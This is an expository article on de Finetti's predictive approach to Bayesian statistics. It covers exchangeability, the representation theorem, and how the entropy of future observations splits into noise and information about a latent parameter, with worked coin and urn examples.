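# De Finetti's predictive approach to uncertainty about latent parameters

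## Exchangeable observations and the parameter behind them

De Finetti's predictive approach is a way of doing Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as data arrive. Textbook Bayesian statistics starts by assigning probabilities to the possible values of a latent parameter, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a coin's bias or a survey respondent's political outlook. Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), an Italian mathematician, started instead by assigning probabilities to observations, such as the next toss of the coin or the respondent's next answer. His representation theorem, a central result of his *La prévision* (1937), gives a condition under which the two starting points are equivalent.

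Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads. A forecaster can describe her uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution, such as one that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Or she can leave θ out and state only the probability of heads on the first toss and on each later toss, given every possible sequence of earlier results. This complete set of forecasts is a predictive rule. The probabilities it assigns to future tosses after a given sequence of results form a predictive distribution.

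A forecaster can turn a distribution over θ into forecasts simply by averaging over the possible values of θ. The reverse step is less obvious, because the bias θ does not appear in a list of forecasts. De Finetti showed that the list still determines a distribution over θ if the forecaster thinks the order of the tosses does not matter.

### A judgement about order

A sequence of observations is exchangeable for a forecaster if reordering the observations does not change the joint probability the forecaster assigns to them. In *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, a primer for economists, Poirier (2010) gives the example of three exchangeable coin tosses. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 must have equal probability. An infinite sequence is infinitely exchangeable if the same holds for every reordering of finitely many of its members.

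Exchangeability greatly reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster must specify. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, so a forecaster with no restrictions on her beliefs must specify 1,023 probabilities. Under exchangeability she needs only ten, which are the probabilities that the first toss is a head, that the first two are both heads, and so on up to all ten.

Exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not the physical process that generates the observations. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) illustrates this with an urn that holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws balls at random, and the forecaster judges that the order of the colours is uninformative. Mathematically, her beliefs match an experiment in which a lottery first picks the urn's composition and balls are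 then drawn at random with replacement. No lottery actually took place, because the urn's composition was fixed all along. The lottery only describes how she uses what she sees.

A forecaster can also reject exchangeability. If she suspects that the person tossing the coin is learning to control it, recent tosses are more relevant than early ones, and 0011 may be more probable than 1100. Poirier observes that anyone who argues against exchangeability admits to having information about the observations from outside the data.

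Exchangeable observations are usually dependent in the forecaster's beliefs, even when nothing physical connects them. Suppose a coin is drawn from a bag that holds two kinds in equal numbers, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34, so after one head the probability of another is 0.34 divided by 0.5, or 0.68. The first head raises the probability of a second only because it is evidence about which kind of coin was drawn.

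Without this dependence, nobody could learn from experience. Fortini and Petrone point out that if the forecaster believed the observations were independent, her forecast for the next one would be the same whatever had come before. If she initially gave heads a probability of 1/2, she would still give it 1/2 after a thousand heads. The familiar phrase "independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias" omits a condition, since the tosses are independent only given θ and are dependent for anyone who does not know it.

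### The representation theorem

For binary observations the theorem runs as follows. Let $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ be an infinitely exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is exactly one probability distribution π on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every length n and every particular sequence containing s ones,

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

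The expression inside the integral is the probability of that sequence for independent tosses of a coin with known bias θ. The integral averages this probability over π, which Bayesians call the prior, the distribution over the parameter before any data. The forecaster assumed neither a bias nor a prior when she judged the order irrelevant. Poirier stresses that the prior's existence is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. The theorem requires an infinitely exchangeable sequence and can fail for a finite one.

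Two people who both regard a sequence of tosses as infinitely exchangeable may give quite different forecasts, but they can differ only over π, since both use the same expression $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$.

Observations with more than two possible values need more than a single bias to describe them. In the general theorem a whole probability distribution F takes the place of θ, and π becomes a distribution over possible Fs:

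$$P(X_1\in B_1,\ldots,X_n\in B_n)=\int F(B_1)\times\cdots\times F(B_n)\;\pi(dF).$$

Here $B_1,\ldots,B_n$ are any sets of possible values, and $F(B_1)$ is the probability that F gives to the first of them.

De Finetti treated real-valued observations in 1938. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to a large class of abstract spaces in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products* (1955). Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1979 that the theorem can fail without some condition on the space. *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* (Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, 2000) states it for Polish spaces, which include the real numbers, vectors and nearly everything else that statisticians record. On these spaces, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its members are independent draws from F, given F.

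The general version is hard to use because few people can say what they believe about every possible distribution on the real line. Further judgements about the observations narrow the choice. Poirier gives the example of a forecaster whose beliefs about a sequence of real numbers are infinitely exchangeable. She also thinks that, for any number of observations, rotating the list of them (treated as a point in space) leaves its probability density unchanged. Her beliefs must then match those of someone sampling from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance, so the variance is the only unknown part of F.

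### One limit for frequencies and forecasts

The theorem also says what θ is in terms of tosses. With probability one, the share of heads settles towards some value as the tosses go on, and θ is that value. Fortini and Petrone put beside this a fact about the forecasts, which de Finetti had proved for binary sequences: the predictive probability of heads converges too, and to the same value. In symbols, with $s_n$ the number of heads in the first n tosses,

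$$\frac{s_n}{n}\to\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X_{n+1}=1\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)\to\theta.$$

For general observations the same is true of the whole distribution. The observed frequencies and the predictive distribution both converge to F.

Although the coin has one bias, this limit is random for the forecaster because she does not know where the frequency will settle. Suppose she used her predictive rule to generate many endless sequences of tosses. The share of heads might settle at 0.31 in one sequence and at 0.86 in another. The distribution of these limits across the sequences is her prior. If she first observes ten real tosses and generates only continuations of those ten, the distribution of the limits is her posterior, the distribution over the parameter given those tosses.

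So uncertainty about the parameter is uncertainty about observations that have not yet arrived. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply the idea to a clinician who questions a patient in order to judge a mental condition. Nobody will ever observe the condition itself, but the answers to further questions are observable in principle, and under exchangeability the parameter is entirely a function of the endless sequence of answers. A clinician who had the whole sequence would have nothing left to learn about it. (A theorem of the probabilist Joseph Doob gives the matching result for the posterior mean, which converges to the parameter.)

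The phrase "with probability one" refers here to the forecaster's own probability. Poirier notes that the theorem commits the forecaster to believing in a limiting frequency "in his/her personal world", not to its existence in the physical one. If the coin is slowly wearing down, its frequency of heads may not converge, and her confidence that it must follows from her judgment that the order of the tosses is irrelevant.

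### Seven heads in ten tosses

Let the prior be uniform, so that every value of θ is equally plausible at the start, and suppose that ten tosses give seven heads. The probability of that particular sequence is

$$\int_0^1\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac{7!\,3!}{11!}=\frac{1}{1320}.$$

Bayes' rule divides the integrand by this number, which gives the posterior density $1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, known as the Beta(8,4) distribution. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), and each head adds one to the first number while each tail adds one to the second. The mean of Beta(8,4) is 8/12, so the forecast for heads on the next toss is 2/3. The distribution's standard deviation is about 0.13, so the bias is still quite uncertain.

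Forecasts alone give the same figures. Under the uniform prior, the predictive probability of heads after s heads in n tosses is (s+1)/(n+2). Someone could adopt this formula as a predictive rule without any notion of θ and apply it to seven heads followed by three tails. The heads have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on to 7/8, whose product is 1/8. The tails have probabilities 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11, whose product is 1/165. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore 1/1320 again, and any other order of the same ten tosses gives the same answer.

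The uniform prior can also be expressed in terms of observables. Seven heads can fall among ten tosses in 120 orders, each with probability 1/1320, so the probability of getting seven heads is 1/11. Every other number of heads from zero to ten has the same probability. Poirier reports that Thomas Bayes argued for the uniform prior by treating all the possible counts of heads as equally probable.

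The formula also shows that the forecast (s+1)/(n+2) and the observed frequency s/n approach the same limit, since they never differ by more than 1/(n+2). After seven heads in ten tosses, the forecast is 0.667 and the frequency is 0.700. After 700 heads in a thousand tosses, they are 0.6996 and 0.7000.

A forecast for one toss isn't enough to tell how much the forecaster knows about the bias θ. Someone certain that θ is 2/3 and someone with the Beta(8,4) posterior both give heads on the eleventh toss a probability of 2/3, but they differ on the probability that the next two tosses are both heads. The person who is certain gives two heads a probability of 4/9, or about 0.444. The person with the posterior would raise her forecast to 9/13 after another head, so she gives two heads a probability of 2/3 × 9/13, or about 0.462. Because she is uncertain about θ, her forecast for one toss depends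 on the results of the others.

### Why de Finetti began with observations

De Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief and not a property of the world, or as he put it, "Probability does not exist." Bets and scoring rules can measure these beliefs. If a forecaster is penalised by the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), she minimises her expected penalty by stating what she believes. Bets and penalties can be settled only if someone observes the outcome. This is possible for the next coin toss, but no finite number of tosses will settle a bet that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

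In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes connects this attitude with operationalism, the doctrine that a concept gets its meaning from the procedures for measuring it. De Finetti referred to its best-known advocate, the physicist P. W. Bridgman, in the last chapter of his 1937 lectures. Parameters are still useful as tools in this scheme. A distribution over θ is an intermediate step between past observations and forecasts of new ones, whether or not one thinks θ is real.

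Fortini and colleagues also make a practical argument, that a person can always assess predictive distributions, whereas it is unclear what a belief about a parameter means. That seems right for a patient's mental state, which Ye and Namkoong call infinite-dimensional and ill-defined. It is less persuasive for a coin, because most people find a bias easy to think about and a complete predictive rule tedious. Poirier concedes that most researchers think in terms of parameters, and that the theorem's practical value depends on which side of the equation is easier to fill in. Neither side guarantees accuracy, since a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still predict badly.

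### Uncertainty in bits

To compare uncertainty about a parameter with uncertainty about future observations, one needs a common unit. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948, provides it. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the entropy of a quantity X is the surprise to expect on average:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

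A toss has an entropy of 1 bit when the forecast is 1/2, and 0.918 bits when the forecast is 2/3, as it is after the ten tosses above. Entropy is one of several measures of uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) bases the choice among them on the decision at hand. If a forecaster's penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome, her expected penalty is the entropy. If she must name a single number and her penalty is the squared error, she should use the variance instead.

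Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average surprise expected from X once Y is known. For example, X could be the third toss of a coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads, and Y the first two tosses. Two heads, two tails and one of each all have probability 1/3. After two heads, the forecast probability of heads is 3/4 and the entropy of the third toss is 0.811 bits. Two tails give the same entropy by symmetry. After one of each, the forecast is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. The conditional entropy is the average over the three cases, 0.874 bits. This average can never rise as more observations come in, but the entropy given one particular history can. If the first toss is a head and the second a tail, the entropy of the next toss rises from 0.918 bits after the head to 1 bit after the tail.

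Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of one quantity from learning another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Before any toss, the third toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning the first two results reduces this to 0.874 bits on average, so the mutual information between the third toss and the first two is 0.126 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the third toss carries the same amount of information about the first two.

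Reducible uncertainty about a toss, which many authors call epistemic, would disappear with enough data, while irreducible or aleatoric uncertainty would remain even after endless observations. In the usual separation, described in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), the irreducible part is the average entropy that remains once the hypothesis is fixed, and the reducible part is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. For the first toss under a uniform prior, a person who learned θ would still have 0.721 bits of uncertainty on average. The other 0.279 bits come from not knowing θ.

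This vocabulary is disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects equating epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty, and *Position* (2025) observes that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the class of models under consideration. A forecaster who also measured the speed and spin of each toss might eliminate much of the 0.721 bits of uncertainty attributed to chance. For a fixed exchangeable sequence, though, the boundary is clear. Infinitely many observations would reveal only F, so the irreducible part is the uncertainty about the next observation that remains when F is known.

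## What the entropy of future observations says about the parameter

The joint entropy of any number of future tosses splits into a reducible and an irreducible part, just as the entropy of one toss does. Only the reducible part is uncertainty about the parameter. High entropy may therefore mean that the forecaster has much to learn about the parameter, or only that the tosses are noisy.

### Noise and information

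Suppose a forecaster has seen a history h of n tosses and is thinking about the next m, written $X_{n+1:n+m}$. The entropy of all m together, given this history, is their joint predictive entropy. If she learned θ, this entropy would fall, and the expected fall is the mutual information between θ and the m tosses. The joint predictive entropy is therefore whatever would remain after she learned θ, plus that information. Given θ, the tosses are independent and equally uncertain, and the entropies of independent quantities add up. What would remain is thus m times the entropy of one toss:

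$$H(X_{n+1:n+m}\mid h)=m\,H(X_{n+1}\mid\theta,h)+I(\theta;X_{n+1:n+m}\mid h).$$

Here $H(X_{n+1}\mid\theta,h)$ is an average over the values of θ still plausible after h. Multiplying it by m gives the expected noise in the m tosses. The mutual information is the part that measures how much those tosses would reveal about θ.

The derivation relies on the answers being independent given θ, so it also covers a questionnaire in which every question is different. In that case, one adds up the expected noise of each answer instead of multiplying one answer's expected noise by m.

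The information term can also be read as the extra loss a forecaster expects from not knowing θ. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (Haussler and Opper, 1996) compares a forecaster who knows θ with one who has only a prior. Each forecaster's loss on an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave it. Over m observations, the expected total loss of the forecaster without θ exceeds the other's by exactly the mutual information between θ and the observations.

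### Three coins with the same forecast

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between noise and ignorance with two coins. The forecaster knows that coin A is fair. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, and she considers both equally likely. We can add a coin C, whose bias has a uniform prior. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 for each coin, so the next toss of each has an entropy of 1 bit.

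The coins differ once she considers ten tosses. Coin A has 1,024 equally probable sequences, so its joint entropy is 10 bits, all of it noise. Coin B has only two possible sequences, so its joint entropy is 1 bit, all of it information about the coin. For coin C, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable, which contributes $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. Given the number of heads, their order adds 4.99 bits on average, for a total of 8.45. The expected noise is ten times 0.721, or 7.21 bits, so ten tosses carry 1.23 bits of information about the bias.

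| Entropy or information, in bits | Coin A (fair) | Coin B (two-headed or two-tailed) | Coin C (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed marginal entropy of ten tosses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint predictive entropy of ten tosses | 10 | 1 | 8.45 |
| Expected noise in ten tosses | 10 | 0 | 7.21 |
| Information about the bias in ten tosses | 0 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Expected fall in next-toss entropy after one toss | 0 | 1 | 0.082 |

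If joint predictive entropy measured ignorance, ignorance would be greatest for coin A and least for coin B, although coin A is the only one about which there is nothing to learn. Summed marginal entropy, which adds the entropies of the ten tosses computed one at a time, is the same for every coin because it ignores the information that the tosses carry about one another.

The problem also arises with biased coins. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* considers a coin with a known 70% chance of heads and gives an entropy of 0.881 bits per toss and no shared information between past and future tosses. Ten tosses of this coin have a joint entropy of 8.81 bits, which is more than coin C's 8.45, even though coin C's bias is unknown.

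### Why the expected fall in entropy does better

A comparison of entropies before and after an observation removes the noise. Let X be the next toss and Y a later one. Applying the identity to Y, first given the history alone and then given the history and X, yields

$$H(Y\mid h)=H(Y\mid\theta,h)+I(\theta;Y\mid h),$$
$$H(Y\mid X,h)=H(Y\mid\theta,X,h)+I(\theta;Y\mid X,h).$$

Someone who already knows θ learns nothing about Y from X, so the two noise terms are equal. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

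$$H(Y\mid h)-H(Y\mid X,h)=I(\theta;Y\mid h)-I(\theta;Y\mid X,h)=I(X;Y\mid h).$$

The last step is the definition of mutual information, so the expected fall in the entropy of Y equals the mutual information between the new toss and the later one. The same argument works if Y is a target set of future observations, and the result is then the expected information gain that many methods use to choose questions.

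For coin A, the entropy does not fall, because no toss changes the forecast for the next. For coin B, it falls by the full bit, because one toss shows which kind of coin it is. For coin C, one toss moves the probability of heads from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. Either probability gives an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the entropy falls by 0.082 bits.

In an exchangeable sequence, this fall may be small, but it is never zero while the forecaster is uncertain about F, the distribution behind the sequence. For any set S of possible outcomes, the probability that both X and Y land in S is the average of $F(S)^2$. If X and Y were independent given the history, it would be the square of the average of F(S). The two are equal only if F(S) has no variance, meaning that the forecaster already knows it.

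Differences in entropy have a further advantage for measurements on a continuous scale, such as height. The entropy of such a quantity, called differential entropy, depends on the unit. Switching from metres to centimetres adds $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, to the entropy of each measurement, although nobody knows any less about the height. The expected fall in entropy stays the same, because the same number of bits is added before and after.

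### The size of the fall depends on the target

On average, one toss lowers the entropy of the next toss twelve times as much for coin B as for coin C, yet ten tosses carry more information about the bias of coin C. This is because there is only 1 bit to learn about coin B, and the first toss supplies it. The first toss of coin C supplies 0.279 bits, and the total passes 1 bit only at the seventh toss. The better coin to toss depends on how many tosses the forecaster can make and what she wants to predict.

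The entropy of a single later toss also reflects only part of what she has learned. The first toss of coin C lowers the entropy of one later toss by 0.082 bits, the joint entropy of ten later tosses by 0.223 bits, and that of a hundred by 0.272 bits. As the number of later tosses grows, the reduction approaches 0.279 bits, which is the information the first toss carries about θ. It cannot exceed that amount, because the first toss provides information about later ones only through θ.

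This matters most when the forecaster already knows the bias fairly well. In the earlier example, after seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Averaged over her posterior, the irreducible part is 0.861 bits, which leaves 0.057 bits reducible. But one more toss is expected to lower the entropy of the toss after it by only 0.004 bits. If she took that small gain to mean she had almost finished learning, she would overlook reducible uncertainty more than ten times as large.

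The ten tosses also show that the level of total entropy is a poor measure of progress. Total entropy fell by about 8%, from 1 bit to 0.918, while the reducible part fell by about 80%, from 0.279 to 0.057. The irreducible part rose from 0.721 to 0.861 bits because seven heads and three tails made it implausible that the coin almost always lands the same way. Averaged over all possible histories, the irreducible part stays at 0.721, but in any one history it can rise or fall.

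"Irreducible" here means the noise that the forecaster currently expects to remain, which may differ from the noise that does remain. Suppose coin C lands heads 95% of the time. Its long-run entropy is then 0.286 bits per toss, so the forecaster's uncertainty about a toss will eventually fall by 0.714 bits, not the 0.279 she expected at the start. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses this point and tests it on simple models that allow exact calculation, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The expected reduction was sometimes a poor guide to the actual long-run reduction when data were few, and the error shrank as data accumulated. In these tests, the expected reduction was a better estimate of how much the next observation would actually reveal about the parameters.

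### How much there is to learn

The noise term grows in proportion to the number of future tosses, but the information term does not, and its behaviour depends on how many values θ can take.

Suppose first that θ has a countable list of possible values and is identifiable, meaning that different values give different probabilities to the observations. Haussler and Opper prove that the information m observations give about θ never exceeds the entropy of θ and approaches it as m grows. If the list is finite, the gap shrinks exponentially fast. For a coin from the earlier bag, which lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, the entropy of θ is 1 bit. The first toss gives 0.278 bits, almost the same as for coin C, and ten tosses give 0.935 bits in total. Their bound implies that the gap after m tosses is at most a constant multiple of $0.8^m$.

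*Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) derives a matching upper bound from the joint entropy. If a process picks one of several components at random and then follows it, the entropy of a sequence is at most the entropy of the choice plus the average entropy of the components. Part of the joint entropy grows linearly with the length of the sequence. Physicists call the limit of the remainder the excess entropy. For exchangeable observations, this is the total information they carry about the parameter. It equals 0 for coin A and 1 bit for coin B or a coin from the bag.

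For coin C the total has no upper limit, because the bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and writing it out exactly would take infinitely many digits. Ten tosses carry 1.23 bits of information about the bias, a hundred carry 2.74, and a thousand carry 4.38. Once the number of tosses is large, each fourfold increase adds about 1 bit.

The reason lies in the precision of the estimate. The typical error in estimating a bias from m tosses is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so four times as many tosses halve the error. The forecaster can then distinguish twice as many values of θ, which is worth one more bit. With d parameters, each of them contributes in the same way, and for smooth models

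$$I(\theta;X_{1:m})\approx\frac d2\log_2 m+\text{constant}.$$

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, established this rate for a Bayesian forecaster's extra loss when the true parameter is fixed. Averaging that loss over the prior gives the mutual information. The constant depends on the prior and on how sharply the outcome probabilities change with θ. For coin C it is about −0.60 bits, so the approximation for a hundred tosses is 2.72 bits, close to the exact value of 2.74. The approximation is less accurate for ten tosses, where it gives 1.06 bits and the exact value is 1.23.

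Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) derive the logarithm from the shape of the posterior in *Signatures of Infinity*. With many observations, the posterior is nearly normal with variance proportional to 1/m, so its differential entropy falls by ½ log m for each parameter. They note that this looks odd at first, because the differential entropy of θ falls towards minus infinity, rather than zero, as the forecaster becomes certain. A single value of this entropy is therefore hard to interpret, but the difference between two values measures information, as it did for the future observations.

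The coefficient of $\log m$ depends on how smoothly the probability of the observations varies with the parameter. Haussler and Opper consider observations that never fall below an unknown threshold θ and become exponentially less likely above it. The smallest of m such observations typically lies within about $1/m$ of θ, so it locates the threshold much more precisely than the usual $1/\sqrt m$. The information then grows like $\log m$, twice the usual rate for one parameter. They also consider an unknown continuous function observed through noise, which no finite list of parameters can describe. With a prior from the family that describes random diffusion, the information grows like $\sqrt m$.

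### A small part of a large total

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) show in *Predictability, complexity and learning* how easily noise can hide these differences. They simulated three chains of a billion binary variables, called spins. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, they drew a new random strength every 400,000 spins. In the third, the strengths changed just as often, but distant spins also influenced each other, so there were many strengths to learn.

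When the researchers plotted the entropy of a block of spins against its length, all three chains gave nearly straight lines. The differences between the chains showed only after the researchers subtracted the linear part. The remainder was constant for the chain with a fixed strength, grew logarithmically with block length for the chain with a single changing strength, and grew as a power of block length for the chain with many strengths. These chains are not exchangeable, since a spin depends on its neighbours, but the linear part of their entropy is noise in the same sense as for coins.

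The linear part also disappears from the information that past observations carry about future ones. Bialek and colleagues conclude that the share of the total entropy that is useful for prediction approaches zero as the record grows. For coin C, the information about the bias makes up 15% of the joint entropy of ten tosses and 0.6% of the joint entropy of a thousand. A 1% error in estimating the joint entropy of a thousand tosses is therefore larger than the information about the bias.

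A finite future captures only part of what the past reveals about θ. Crutchfield and Marzen find that M past observations and N future ones share information that grows like

$$\frac d2\log_2\frac{MN}{M+N}.$$

A hundred tosses of coin C carry 2.25 bits of information about the next hundred tosses and 2.74 bits about the coin's bias. As N goes to infinity, the fraction inside the logarithm tends to M, and the past carries as much information about the future as about θ. For two adjacent blocks of equal length, *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011) reports the same logarithmic growth, again with a coefficient of half the number of parameters.

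Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from such growth. Bialek and colleagues propose it as a general measure of the complexity of a process. Crutchfield and Marzen attribute it more specifically to θ being drawn at random once and then staying fixed for the whole sequence. They split the information shared by past and future into a part that would remain if θ were known and a part that exists only because θ is unknown. Exchangeability makes the first part zero, so for coins the growth does measure the number of parameters. In other sequences the first part can itself grow without limit, as it does in some systems at the onset of chaos, so a logarithmic curve alone does not prove that there is a hidden parameter to learn.

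### The entropy of an endless future

De Finetti's theorem connects the parameter to an endless sequence of observations, so it is tempting to measure uncertainty about the parameter by the entropy of the whole future. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, define it this way. They use a language model to predict a person's answers and to select informative questions, for example for a student or a survey respondent. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of all future answers given the answers so far, $H(X_{n+1:\infty}\mid h)$ in the notation used here. (The paper's printed entropy formulas use $\log p$ instead of $\log(1/p)$ and omit the minus sign that this requires.)

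This measure is infinite when answers are noisy. The joint predictive entropy of m answers includes m times the expected noise per answer, which grows without limit unless the noise is zero. Even if a coin is known to be fair, the entropy of its endless sequence of future tosses is infinite. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that such a coin's past and future tosses share no information, yet each contains an infinite amount. The same problem arises with a respondent who might answer the same question differently on another day. The entropy of her future answers is infinite both before and after the next question, so the difference between the two is undefined.

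Dividing the entropy by m gives a finite limit, but that limit measures only the noise in the tosses, because the average information per toss about the parameter tends to zero as m grows. The entropy per toss tends to 1 bit for coin A, 0 for coin B and 0.721 for coin C, so coin A again ranks first, even though there is nothing to learn about its parameter.

Mittal and colleagues equate uncertainty about θ with predictive uncertainty about the infinite sequence, but the same distinction qualifies this claim. The sequence determines θ, so a distribution over infinite sequences implies a distribution over θ. But the entropy of the sequence includes uncertainty about both θ and the individual tosses, which θ does not determine.

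Their example with normally distributed observations shows one way to remove the noise. Each observation equals θ plus noise of variance τ², and the forecaster's posterior for θ has variance σ². Her forecast has variance σ² + τ² for the next observation and σ² + τ²/m for the average of the next m observations. As m grows, the noise averages out and leaves only her uncertainty about θ. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 9, the variance is 10 for one observation and 1.09 for the average of a hundred.

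With entropy, one can reach a finite answer by subtracting before letting the future become endless. For any finite m, the noise in the next m observations cancels from the expected fall in their entropy. Only then does one let m grow. If X is the new observation and $Y_{1:m}$ are the m observations after it,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\bigl[H(Y_{1:m}\mid h)-H(Y_{1:m}\mid X,h)\bigr]=I(X;\theta\mid h).$$

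This limit is the information that the new observation carries about the parameter, which is 0.279 bits for the first toss of coin C. It cannot exceed the entropy of the new observation, so an answer to a question with four options carries at most 2 bits. When the questions differ, the limit includes only information about the aspects of the person that affect answers to future questions. For example, information about how well a student handles decimals adds nothing to the limit if no later answer depends on that skill.

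The alternative is to choose a finite target set at the outset. Wang and colleagues do this in their experiments, although their definition uses an infinite future. In each trial, the system chose from 20 questions to reduce its uncertainty about the answers to five others. One of their data sets consists of mathematics questions with four options each, so the joint entropy of five answers is at most 10 bits. This entropy still includes noise, but the noise cancels when one compares the expected effects of different questions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also recommends using a finite number of new observations in practice, because the longer a simulated future runs, the further it is likely to depart from the real one.

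## Choosing a rule for predicting the next observation

Every entropy calculated so far depends on the forecaster's predictive rule. That rule is a one-line formula for a coin with a uniform prior, but a patient's answers or a table of medical records have no obvious formula, so the forecaster has to choose a rule.

### What a rule commits the forecaster to

Multiplying a rule's one-step forecasts, starting with the one made before any data, gives the probability of any finite sequence:

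$$P(x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

For ten tosses, the rule contains one forecast for the first toss, two for the second (one after each possible result), and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That makes 1,023 forecasts, the same as the number of probabilities needed to specify unrestricted beliefs about the ten tosses. Fortini and Petrone point out that this extends to infinite sequences because, by a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea, each set of one-step forecasts determines exactly one joint distribution. A forecaster's rule therefore determines her beliefs about every event involving the observations, such as the first and tenth tosses matching, or the share of heads converging to a value above 0.9.

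The theorem doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are sensible. A rule that gives heads probability 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail is valid, but it isn't exchangeable. The next section covers tests for whether a rule implies a parameter.

### Forecasts from a prior

The traditional choice is to write down a prior and a likelihood, which gives the probability of an observation for each value of the parameter. The forecast averages the likelihood over the posterior:

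$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta.$$

*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) gives a simple case. The observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations, the forecast for the next one is a normal distribution whose mean is the sum of the observations divided by n+1, and whose variance is 1 + 1/(n+1). After ten observations the variance is 1.09, of which 0.09 comes from not knowing θ.

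A prediction rule derived from a prior and a likelihood is automatically exchangeable if the likelihood treats observations as independent given θ. This approach suits problems where observations are few but the kind of data is well understood, because the prior and likelihood supply information that the observations don't. But more data will not correct a wrong likelihood. For example, a forecaster who assumes a normal distribution will keep predicting a single peak even if the observations clearly form two.

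Computation is the other difficulty, because few combinations of prior and likelihood give a closed formula. For the rest, statisticians usually run Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many parameter values from the posterior, and they may have to run it again whenever a new observation arrives.

### Urns

An urn rule produces forecasts by counting. In the Pólya urn, someone starts with α balls, of which $\alpha_1$ are white and the rest black. She draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If $s_n$ of the first n draws were white, the next is white with probability

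$$P(X_{n+1}=1\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\alpha_1+s_n}{\alpha+n}.$$

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, this is the uniform prior's formula, (s+1)/(n+2). Fortini and Petrone note that the urn was proposed as a model of contagion, but Bayesian statisticians use it to describe how a forecaster's information changes. The draws are exchangeable, and the share of white balls converges to a random limit with a Beta($\alpha_1$, $\alpha-\alpha_1$) distribution.

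The initial balls act like earlier observations. If the urn starts with ten of each colour, seven white draws in ten raise the forecast from 0.5 to only 17/30, or about 0.567. The formula also works when α and $\alpha_1$ are not whole numbers.

The urn's forecast is a weighted average of the initial guess $\alpha_1/\alpha$ and the observed frequency $s_n/n$. Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker proved a converse. If binary observations are exchangeable, and the forecast responds to the data and is linear in the observed frequency for every n, then the prior must be a Beta distribution. So a forecaster who always averages an initial guess with the observed frequency in this way is implicitly using a Beta prior.

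Someone who knows that a coin came from the bag, where every coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, should not use an urn rule to predict its tosses. The forecast for heads is 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head and 0.765 after two. An urn that starts with 8/9 of a ball of each colour gives the same three forecasts. But after ten heads in a row the urn gives 0.925, while the forecast for the coin can never exceed 0.8.

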